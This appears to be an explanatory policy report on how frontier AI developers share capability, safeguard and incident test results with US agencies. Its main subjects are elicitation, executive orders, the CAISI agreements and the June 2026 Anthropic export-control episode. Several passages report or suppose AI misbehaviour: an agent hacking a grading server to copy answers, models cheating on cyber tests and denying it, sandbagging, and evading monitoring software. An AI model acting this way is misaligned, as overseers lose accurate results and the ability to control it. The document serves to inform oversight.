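# How frontier AI companies report capability and risk test results to the US government

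## What frontier AI tests measure and how results reach the government

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models and test them for what they can do and what harm they could cause. Without the results, it is hard for US officials to judge how fast AI is advancing, or whether a new model could help someone break into a power company's network or make a chemical weapon. But the companies hold the models and run the first tests, and as of December 2026 no federal law in force requires them to share the results, so each company largely decides what officials see, in what form and when.

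### One cyber test, run four ways

Suppose a company finishes training a model and wants to know how good it is at breaking into computers. Its testers might build, say, forty small practice networks, hide a security flaw in each, and count how many the model gets into.

| Version of the model | Safeguards | Testers' effort | Networks entered, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model, May | On | One attempt, no extra tools | 3 |
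| Finished model, May | Off | One attempt, no extra tools | 22 |
| Finished model, May | Off | Ten attempts, with hacking tools | 34 |
| Saved version from March | Off | One attempt, no extra tools | 13 |

Safeguards such as trained refusals, filters and account checks stop a model from giving dangerous help. With them on, the model refuses most of the tasks, so its score of 3 mainly reflects how often it didn't refuse. With them off, the same model gets into 22 networks. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, so 22 is a much better measure of capability.

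A risk evaluation is an assessment of the harm a model could cause, given its capabilities, its safeguards and who can use it. It needs both numbers and other information, such as how hard it is to get past the model's refusals, whether the company will sell access to anyone or only to vetted security firms, and how closely the practice networks resemble real ones. A company that reports only the 3 shows officials that the safeguards held against one set of plain requests. Officials still don't know what would happen if someone got around the safeguards, or stole the model and ran it without any.

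Developers frequently give the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, models with reduced safeguards or none, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the standards agency that houses the centre. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* reports that this is meant to help the government's testers understand what the models can do without restrictions.

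The model is the same at 22 and at 34. The difference is elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. A low score is therefore hard to interpret, because it can mean that the model is weak or that the testers gave up early, and a determined attacker may well try harder than they did. Without a description of the elicitation, a result is close to useless for judging danger. Officials also cannot assume that everyone does this the same way. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which asks for comments on a draft guide, CAISI's staff wrote that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

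The March version is a checkpoint, a saved version of a model from one point in its training. Companies can test checkpoints as they go, and the rise from 13 to 22 in two months gives some idea of how fast the model is improving, which a single score can't. Checkpoints also cause confusion about which version a score describes. If a company tests one version in April, trains it further and releases the new version in June, the April score describes a version that was never released.

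Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model, often before any public release. For example, its engineers might have the May model write code and run experiments through the summer. The public usually learns what a model can do from its system card (some companies call it a model card), the document a company publishes about the model's tests, limits and safeguards. The card normally appears when the model goes on sale, so a company could use a model that can enter 34 of 40 networks internally for months with no public document about it.

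### Four kinds of disclosure that people run together

A company that says it is "working with the government" on testing may have given officials access to a model, sent them its own test results, notified them of an incident, or published a system card that anyone can read. Doing one does not commit the company to the others, and officials learn different things from each.

Officials with access to a model can run their own tests, including ones the company never thought of or preferred not to run. They can also use classified test material that they could not show to most of the company's staff. The CAISI agreements that NIST announced in May support testing in classified environments. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that a review window before release gives agencies time to probe a model for offensive and defensive cyber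 uses.

Officials don't get the model's history this way. They have one version for a limited time. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, provides for voluntary access of up to 30 days before a company releases a model to its first trusted partners outside government. Congressional Research Service analysts warned that the review might be too short to identify the risks. Without the company's earlier findings, a government team may also spend a week rediscovering a prompting technique that the company's testers had already found.

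The company's own test results can fill much of that gap. Its testers know the model, have had it for months, and can compare several checkpoints. Some things are also very hard to measure from outside, such as how much a model speeds up the company's own research, because the people and the work are inside the company. The drawback is that the company chose the tests, decided how much effort to put into them, and picked which results to send.

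Government access to a model is more useful when the developer also shares its test results. CAISI's testing depends on developers sharing information, Nextgov/FCW reported. Congressional Research Service analysts expected that companies in the voluntary framework might face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Officials could not answer most of those questions just by running the model.

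**Incident notices.** An incident notice describes something that a model, or a person using one, actually did, while a test estimates what a model could do under set conditions. For example, during the cyber test a model might leave the practice networks, break into the company's own grading server and copy the answers. Its score might go up, but officials would learn of the break-in, which matters more, only through an incident notice.

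The fullest official definition of a "control incident" comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October. CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian government networks. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that "super intelligence", or SI, is the president's preferred term for artificial intelligence, so in these documents it does not mean a machine cleverer than people. The guidance concerns agents, AI systems that act on their own in pursuit of a goal. A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set on the task, or the measures that keep humans in charge. The break-in at the grading server would count, because the definition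 does not require harm to anyone outside the company. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The word "uninstructed" excludes many events in which an agent follows an attacker's commands. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so the event is not primarily a control incident, though it may well be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities, has a wider scope that covers attacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. A company's promise to "report incidents" is hard to evaluate until the company says which definition it is using.

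Incident notices also follow a different schedule from test results. Slides from that workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), describe incident reporting as a formal notice, usually from a company to an authority, within a defined period after the event. They describe information sharing as a continuing exchange in several directions, for learning and prevention. Routine test results fit better under information sharing. The slides include a warning against designing information-sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger reporting obligations, presumably because a company will send fewer ordinary results if any of them might start a legal deadline.

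A lack of notices is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong, because a company can only report what its monitoring catches, and notifying the government is voluntary under the October guidance. The agencies list government notification separately from telling affected parties and from sharing information with the public.

System cards differ from other reports to the government because the public can read them too. Their readers can include members of Congress, agencies with no testing agreement, and researchers at rival companies who might notice that a score looks odd. Officials also learn which claims a company is prepared to defend in public. However, the cards are less detailed, since a careful company will leave out anything that would help an attacker.

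For the public, government testing has not been much of a substitute for cards. The earlier agreements that gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing, according to the Congressional Research Service, and ABC News reported that the testing centre had stopped publishing its research by November 2026. The public learns least about models that the companies never put on sale. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased, so a few officials have tested systems that may have no card.

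### Who receives the information

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the government's main point of contact for frontier AI companies. It grew out of the US AI Safety Institute, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to reform in 2025 (NIST, 2025). In autumn 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its job includes making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models. Anthropic and OpenAI made their first agreements with the AI Safety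 Institute in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed with CAISI in May 2026, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

CAISI convened the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from several agencies. Evaluators from across government may join CAISI's tests, and they regularly give feedback through the taskforce. It is the closest thing to a shared forum for specialists, such as weapons experts, whom a standards agency does not have on its own staff.

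The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive US systems. Its role in AI testing comes mostly from Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order calls for a classified process for measuring cyber capability, and the NSA's director decides which models reach the threshold and become "covered frontier models". In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that this lets one official both set the standard and decide who meets it. The agency also has a Super Intelligence Security Center, which worked on the October incident guidance.

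The Office of the National Cyber Director coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. The NSA's director must consult the office's head, Sean Cairncross, before designating a model. Cairncross may also have a role in CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an October report in The Information that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to co-manage the centre about six months earlier.

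### What officials use the results for

The most urgent use of these results is preparing defences. If a new model can find flaws in software that hospitals and banks run, somebody has to repair that software before attackers get an equally capable model. Executive Order 14409 directs the Treasury and other agencies to work with industry to set up a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for such flaws, confirms them and decides which repairs come first. The order also aims to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. A headline score like 22 out of 40 is little help for this work. Defenders need to know early which kinds of flaw the model found, in what sort of software and at what cost.

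Officials also use results to decide policy. The NSA's designation of a model is one such decision. A much blunter one was the administration's requirement that Anthropic suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service analysis. Congress has a broader choice between keeping the voluntary approach and requiring tests before release. Here the risk evaluation matters more than the capability score, because a model with a dangerous ability may call for a different response if it has strong safeguards and few customers than if anyone can buy it.

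Tracking the pace of progress is the most easily overlooked use of test results. NIST gave it as one purpose of the May agreements, which are meant to ensure that the government clearly understands AI capabilities and the international competition. Open-weight foreign models are easier to track in one respect, because anyone can download and run them and the government needs no permission to test them. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model in June 2026, and NIST lists a completed CAISI assessment of it. For an unreleased American model, the government depends on the company for results, and to see a trend it needs dated results from the same test with the same elicitation. In the example, 13 in March and 22 in May make a trend. If the company sends only the May result, and not until September, officials have a single result that is four months old.

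## What companies must report and what they choose to report

From early 2024 until the requirement ended in January 2025, the largest AI developers had to report their models' safety test results to the federal government by law. Several agreements, an executive order, an accord and a task force have followed, but nothing public in them sets a deadline or format for companies to report their own results.

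### A legal duty that lasted about a year

In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven AI companies to make public promises. They would have people inside and outside the company test models before release, share information about risks with governments and each other, and publish reports on what their models could and couldn't do. Fifteen companies had signed by the end of the year and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The promises set no deadlines or reporting format, and there was no penalty for breaking them.

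President Biden made some of this reporting compulsory with Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law under which the Commerce Department can make companies answer surveys about industries that matter to national defence. Wilfully refusing to answer is a crime, but the maximum fine is only $10,000 and the maximum prison term is a year.

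The reporting duty applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models". Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) describes these as large general-purpose models that perform very well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. This definition is hard to apply in advance because nobody knows how a model will perform until it exists, so *Executive Order 14110* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) also set a temporary threshold based on computing power. The duty covered any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. A company can work out how many operations it will use before training starts. By public estimates, no model on sale when Biden signed the order had reached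 10²⁶, so the threshold was aimed at the next generation of models.

Commerce had 90 days to start requiring the information. According to the law firm Brownstein, companies had to provide their current and planned training activities, who owned and held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests. Until NIST had written guidance on testing, companies had to include any results they had on a few named dangers, including help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and self-replication. The order seems to have required companies to report the results of tests they had run, without clearly requiring them to run any.

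Commerce used the power to conduct a mandatory survey of major developers and computing providers, and had collected the first responses by September 2024, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. It released a proposed permanent rule on 9 September, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). The Federal Register published the text two days later as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

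Under the proposed rule, a company would have notified Commerce every quarter of any training run above the threshold that was under way or planned for the next six months, and of any very large computing cluster. Commerce would then have sent the company questions, including some about red-team results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which would have run the scheme, said it needed the information to check that models were safe and reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and were hard for adversaries to misuse.

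The proposal also required some companies to report when they had nothing to report. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, describes these reports as quarterly affirmations. Because these companies would have had to report either way, silence would have meant a missed report. Under a voluntary system, an official who hears nothing from a company for six months can't tell whether it has trained no new model or has trained one and not reported it.

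Commerce hadn't made the rule final when President Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. That day he rescinded Executive Order 14110, which the rule was meant to carry out, and three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under the order. The proposed rule has never taken effect, though Commerce doesn't appear to have formally withdrawn it.

### Agreements with the testing centre

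NIST had already started arranging voluntary access to companies' models while the legal duty was in force. Its August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were memoranda of understanding, which normally record what the parties intend to do but contain little that either can enforce. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST had access to major new models before and after their public release.

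After the reporting duty ended in January 2025, the government no longer had a right to any company's test results, though it still had access to two companies' models.

CAISI later renegotiated both agreements. In May 2026, NIST said the new versions reflected instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, and it announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to the announcement, CAISI evaluates models before and after release and does joint research with the companies. The agreements also support information-sharing and are meant to be flexible enough for the parties to respond quickly as AI advances.

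NIST did not include the texts, and most of the missing details matter for reporting. An outsider can't tell how many days before release a company must provide a model, whether it must provide every frontier model or only those it considers "major", whether it can refuse a particular test, or what the renegotiation changed. Most importantly, "information-sharing" could mean that a company sends its full internal test results every month, or that its staff answer questions when CAISI's testers get stuck. The five companies probably don't all understand the term the same way.

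### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its third section is the closest thing to a current federal procedure for frontier models. It gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up two things.

The agencies first had to build the classified cyber benchmark and choose the score that makes a model a "covered frontier model", which the order doesn't otherwise define. The law firm Latham & Watkins pointed out in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) that the public may never learn the threshold, and that a developer may have to ask the government whether its model is over it. The order allows agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", though.

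The director of the NSA then decides which models meet the threshold. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses that this gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. A company that has worked with CAISI for two years may therefore find that an agency with different habits about secrecy decides whether its model meets the threshold. The order describes developers approaching the government, which they can do while a model is still under development, and gives the NSA no power to demand a model for testing.

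Once a model is covered, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. In return, the government offers protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. Developers can also help officials choose the trusted partners.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that gives officials the model for two days still complies with the order. The period is counted back from the release to partners, which Latham & Watkins notes will usually come before public release, not from the end of training or the date when the company's own staff began using the model. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days, and some people in industry had wanted 14.

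The section of Trump's order ends with a clause stating that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The clause limits only what officials can do under that section. Elsewhere, the Federal Register text of the order preserves any authority that other laws give to agencies. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the commerce secretary used one of those laws to impose a licence requirement on two frontier models.

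Section 3 calls for access to models but not for the company's own test results, so it sets no date or format for them.

A White House official said in early August that the agencies had finished the framework on time and that talks on next steps had begun. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the framework as a voluntary set of cybersecurity tests meant to measure a model's offensive abilities before wider release. The government hasn't published the framework. If it follows the order, it would not cover a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens. CAISI could still test that model if the developer had signed one of its separate agreements.

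### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) reports that an accompanying executive order made "super intelligence" the official term for AI across federal agencies.

The accord is mostly about how companies supervise themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight, and *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) adds that the signatories left room for later federal legislation. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other. House Speaker Mike Johnson, who announced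 it with Trump, called it a statement of principles. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that its scope and enforcement were still unclear that day.

According to published descriptions, outside auditors examine the companies' technology, but those descriptions don't include anyone sending the findings to the government. Outside audits could be very useful to officials, since an auditor might check whether a company's reported scores match its internal records.

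Trump then announced a Super Intelligence Force in early October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the force, and one of its jobs is to carry out the accord. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, writes that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. If that happens, companies could report to a body they run themselves, and the government's access to the results would depend on that body's rules.

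The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends on 12 February 2027. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the members commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risk. The study will cover cyber threats to essential systems, biological and other dual-use risks, and ways to control models and hold someone accountable for them. The members didn't discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account relayed in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

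The task force has been much more forceful about incidents. After Anthropic disclosed that a model in testing had submitted visa applications to a live government website, the task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and its leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notification. They assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and similar events. NIST, the NSA and CISA published their own incident guidance the day after the meeting. However, Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that this guidance is voluntary.

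"Immediately" is a loose deadline, and it applies to incidents, so it doesn't cover a company whose new model doubles its score on a cyber test with nothing going wrong. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software vendor's site, reports that the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. This suggests a softer approach, but it also concerns incidents.

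The texts of the CAISI agreements and the August framework are not public, so either could contain undisclosed terms on test results. A company could presumably leave either arrangement without breaking a law.

### How the government pressed Anthropic

A company with no duty to report can still have good reasons to keep officials informed. Anthropic's experience in June 2026 is the clearest example.

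On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of cyber defenders. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. An official told Axios that officials tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and failed (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

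On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. It required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could have access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's reporting. The requirement didn't cover US citizens, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

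The legal basis was export control. HEAL Security identifies two provisions that the letter cited, neither of which is about reporting test results. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets it require a licence for a product when there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign military intelligence service will use it. Lutnick gave that risk as the reason and mentioned China and Russia, according to a Reuters report that the Miami Herald published as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

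Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. Such letters are fairly common and usually concern sales to particular customers, such as Chinese chip companies. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether other companies' models had the same ability, and whether Commerce had tested them all against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told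 a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter didn't need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. This doesn't fully answer the members, because Kessler was comparing these letters with ordinary licence decisions and they had asked about a separate process for emerging technologies. The legal basis therefore looks plausible but not clear-cut.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, writing that the company had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. He kept the right to change the terms, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The licence requirement ended altogether on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable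 5 became available again the next day.

Anthropic published its own account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that day. It reports that several weaker models could find the software flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found, and that a new filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. It also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that version of events. Kessler told the committee that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models and that Commerce does this work at CAISI, but his testimony doesn't establish how dangerous the bypass was.

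Anthropic also committed to giving government officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, letting them test the safeguards, notifying them of significant jailbreaks (techniques for getting past safeguards), and sending them its threat intelligence before publishing it. Anthropic said it was already doing some of this work, so not all of it resulted from the letter. It promised to notify officials "quickly" but gave no number of days, and it didn't promise to report its capability scores regularly.

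Kessler told the committee that other companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they don't follow the path in the June order. A company has to weigh that remark when deciding whether to join the voluntary framework. Axios reported that OpenAI had also been through government reviews of a model and described them as unsustainable.

This kind of pressure has serious weaknesses as a way of getting test results, though. Officials can only threaten to restrict a model they know about, and here they acted after the release, on a problem that another company's researchers had found. The licence requirement even covered Anthropic's own foreign staff until 26 June, but officials could not have learned from it about a model nobody had mentioned to them. The pressure might also make companies more guarded, because they have seen how quickly the government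 can take a product off the market. A company that volunteers an alarming cyber score may send it later or with less detail.

### Federal instruments compared

The table gives what is public as of December 2026. "Results" means a company's own test results.

| Instrument | Does it bind? | What it asks for | By when | In what form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | No | Testing before release, sharing of risk information, public reports | No date for results | None set |
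| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Yes, until 20 January 2025 | Training plans, control of model weights, red-team results | Commerce to start within 90 days, then ongoing | Commerce survey |
| Proposed Commerce rule, September 2024 | Never took effect | Notice of large training runs and clusters, then answers on matters including red-team results | Every quarter, with 30 days to answer questions | Notification, then written answers |
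| CAISI agreements, 2024 and 2026 | Voluntary | Access to models before and after release, information-sharing | Not public | Not public |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | No | Access to covered frontier models | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners; no date for results | Model access; no form for results |
| Commerce letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | Yes, 12 to 30 June | A licence before foreign nationals get access; no results | Immediately | Licence application |
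| Voluntary framework, August 2026 | No | Cyber testing of frontier models | Before wider release; details not public | Not public |
| Accord, September 2026 | "Morally", in Trump's word | Internal controls, audits, board oversight | No known date for results | None known |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | No rule so far | Disclosure of incidents | "Immediately" for incidents; no date for results | Incident process still in design when announced |

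## Which results a report should contain

None of the federal arrangements in force has a public list of the results a company should send, so the report's writers have to decide what to include. A sensible criterion is whether some official would act differently after reading the result. This excludes much of what companies like to publish, such as scores on mathematics exams, but includes some things that aren't test scores, such as the company's own opinion of how dangerous its model is.

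### What the model can do

A cyber result should show which kinds of attack the model can carry out, as well as a total. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists several abilities separately, including finding flaws in software, turning a flaw into a working attack, writing malware, tricking people into giving up access, and breaking encryption. These call for different preparations. Repairing software helps against a model that finds flaws, but if a new model is suddenly good at impersonating a bank's staff, banks should instead look at how they check who is calling.

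For biological and chemical weapons, a report should mainly show how much the model adds to what a person could already do with textbooks and a search engine. Kolt and colleagues ask for evidence of improvement over existing methods, broken down by stage, from identifying a dangerous agent to making it. A model that can state facts about a pathogen probably needs no special response, but one that can guide a beginner through the laboratory work might justify stronger safeguards, a delayed release or tighter checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA. The report should also describe the testers' expertise, since a non-specialist may not notice that a convincing protocol would fail. Kolt and colleagues wrote detailed lists for cyber and biology but none for chemistry, so a company would have to adapt the biology list for chemical tests.

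Results on autonomous action show what a model can do without human direction, for example whether it can work for a day without help, copy itself to another machine, or get around the software that monitors it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, reports that OpenAI's safety policy tracks several of these abilities separately, including sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Officials could use such results to decide whether to press a company about containment, and whether agencies should let agents built on the model work on government systems.

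Automation of AI research could change officials' expectations about other capabilities. If a model does much of a company's research, its successor may arrive sooner than past experience suggests, and a two-year defence plan may be too slow. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that governments should pay particular attention to this kind of progress and need to decide on restraints before systems can automate AI research.

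A report could include scores on research tasks and a measure of how fast the company's own work is going. OpenAI has a fairly concrete threshold for that speed, which is making a whole generation's improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeping that up for several months. Google DeepMind's policy used to refer to doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024, but Stelling and colleagues found that a later version refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which leaves officials with almost nothing to check a company's figures against.

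### Whether the safeguards work and the model behaves

*Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported in November that safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok failed to stop federal investigators from developing detailed plans for attacks. The investigators work for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Officials who receive only cyber capability scores from the companies would not learn about a weakness like this from them. But the finding doesn't show how much the chatbots added to what a determined person could have worked out alone, so safeguard results are much more useful when reported with capability results on the same subject.

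A useful report includes how often testers got past the safeguards, how long it took them, and whether one trick worked on many different requests. Officials can use these results to judge whether to ask for an urgent repair or a narrower release. A claim that the safeguards "passed" isn't enough, because companies rarely say in advance what would count as passing. Stelling and colleagues scored companies on whether they set numerical targets, such as a bypass rate below 1%, and none scored above 10%.

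Tests of whether a model behaves as intended also affect how far officials can trust its other scores. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five frontier models it gave cyber tests, and that most of them didn't admit it when asked. If the model in the earlier example got into 34 practice networks but found the answers to six of them in a stray file, its hacking score is too high, and its conduct is also worrying. Cheating on a test is weaker evidence about what a model will do in ordinary work, but it's still a good reason for an agency to ask more questions before letting AI agents handle sensitive files unsupervised.

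Other behaviour tests measure whether a model can detect when it is being tested, and whether its written reasoning accurately reflects what it is doing. A company that relies on this reasoning to catch misbehaviour should report how well that works.

The report should also state whether the company thinks the model has crossed one of its own danger thresholds. Under most companies' policies, crossing one should lead to stronger security or safeguards, so officials would learn what the company is likely to do next, and they could ask for its reasoning if they disagree. Providing this should take little new work. OpenAI's policy already calls for a report on capabilities and another on safeguards, which go to an internal advisory group, and the Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed called for similar reports to the chief executive. A copy for the government would need a legal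 review and perhaps some cuts.

A bare yes or no would be hard to use, though. Many thresholds depend on vague phrases like "meaningful uplift", and eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or below for quantifying their thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic also had clauses that let them consider competitors' practices when deciding what safeguards are enough. A company with such a clause could honestly report that its safeguards are adequate when it means that they are no worse than a rival's. So the report should include the threshold's exact wording, the evidence for and against the answer, any serious disagreement among the staff, and whether a comparison with rivals affected the answer.

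### Models that only the company uses

Companies often use a model internally before releasing it, so reports that cover only released models would reach officials late. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which has advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company for at least six weeks before its public announcement. Acharya and Delaney argue in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that internal systems may be well ahead of public ones in AI research, cybersecurity and biotechnology, which makes them a prime target for theft. Officials need to know that these models exist to help protect them from foreign spies.

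Internal use also has its own risks. A faulty or compromised model that helps build its successor could introduce security holes into the code or corrupt the training data. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) listed questions about internal use. They started from published research on internal deployment and automated AI research, looked at what companies already put in system cards, and chose the information they thought would help outsiders deal with the risks. The list is therefore based on informed judgement rather than evidence of what officials have found useful.

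One paper counts a model as internally deployed if the company uses it for "privileged tasks" such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core systems, even if the public can use the same model. Earlier papers usually counted only models that nobody outside the company could use. The wider definition makes sense, because a public model that writes a company's training code can do as much damage there as a secret one. A report to the government should also mention any powerful model that the company has finished but isn't using yet, since someone could still steal it.

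The resulting disclosure table has 15 questions in four categories. This condensed version includes the risks the paper assigns to each category.

| Category | What the company would disclose | Risks of disclosing it |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones and where they are ahead; scores on a few tests of AI research; share of internal model use that goes to internally deployed models | Commercial: rivals learn about research strategy or a coming model, and may speed up in response |
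| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models work without human steering; share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | Commercial: rivals copy workflows. Reputational: little human oversight looks bad |
| Safety measures | Monitoring and controls; how the company stress-tested them; scores on behaviour tests | Security: attackers or a misaligned model learn how to avoid detection. Reputational: poor results become known |
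| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; staff rules; planned responses to worrying behaviour; how the company reviews its practices | Reputational: weak procedures become known. Rivals with stronger procedures may relax theirs |

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by publishing a summary and giving the details privately to regulators or trusted evaluators. This protects companies reasonably well from rivals, and from attackers if the recipients keep the details secure. But they accept that it doesn't protect a company from a regulator who is alarmed by the details. Companies may care about that risk most after Commerce's action against Anthropic in June. Charnock and colleagues also warn that pressure to publish governance details could discourage a company from examining its own practices closely.

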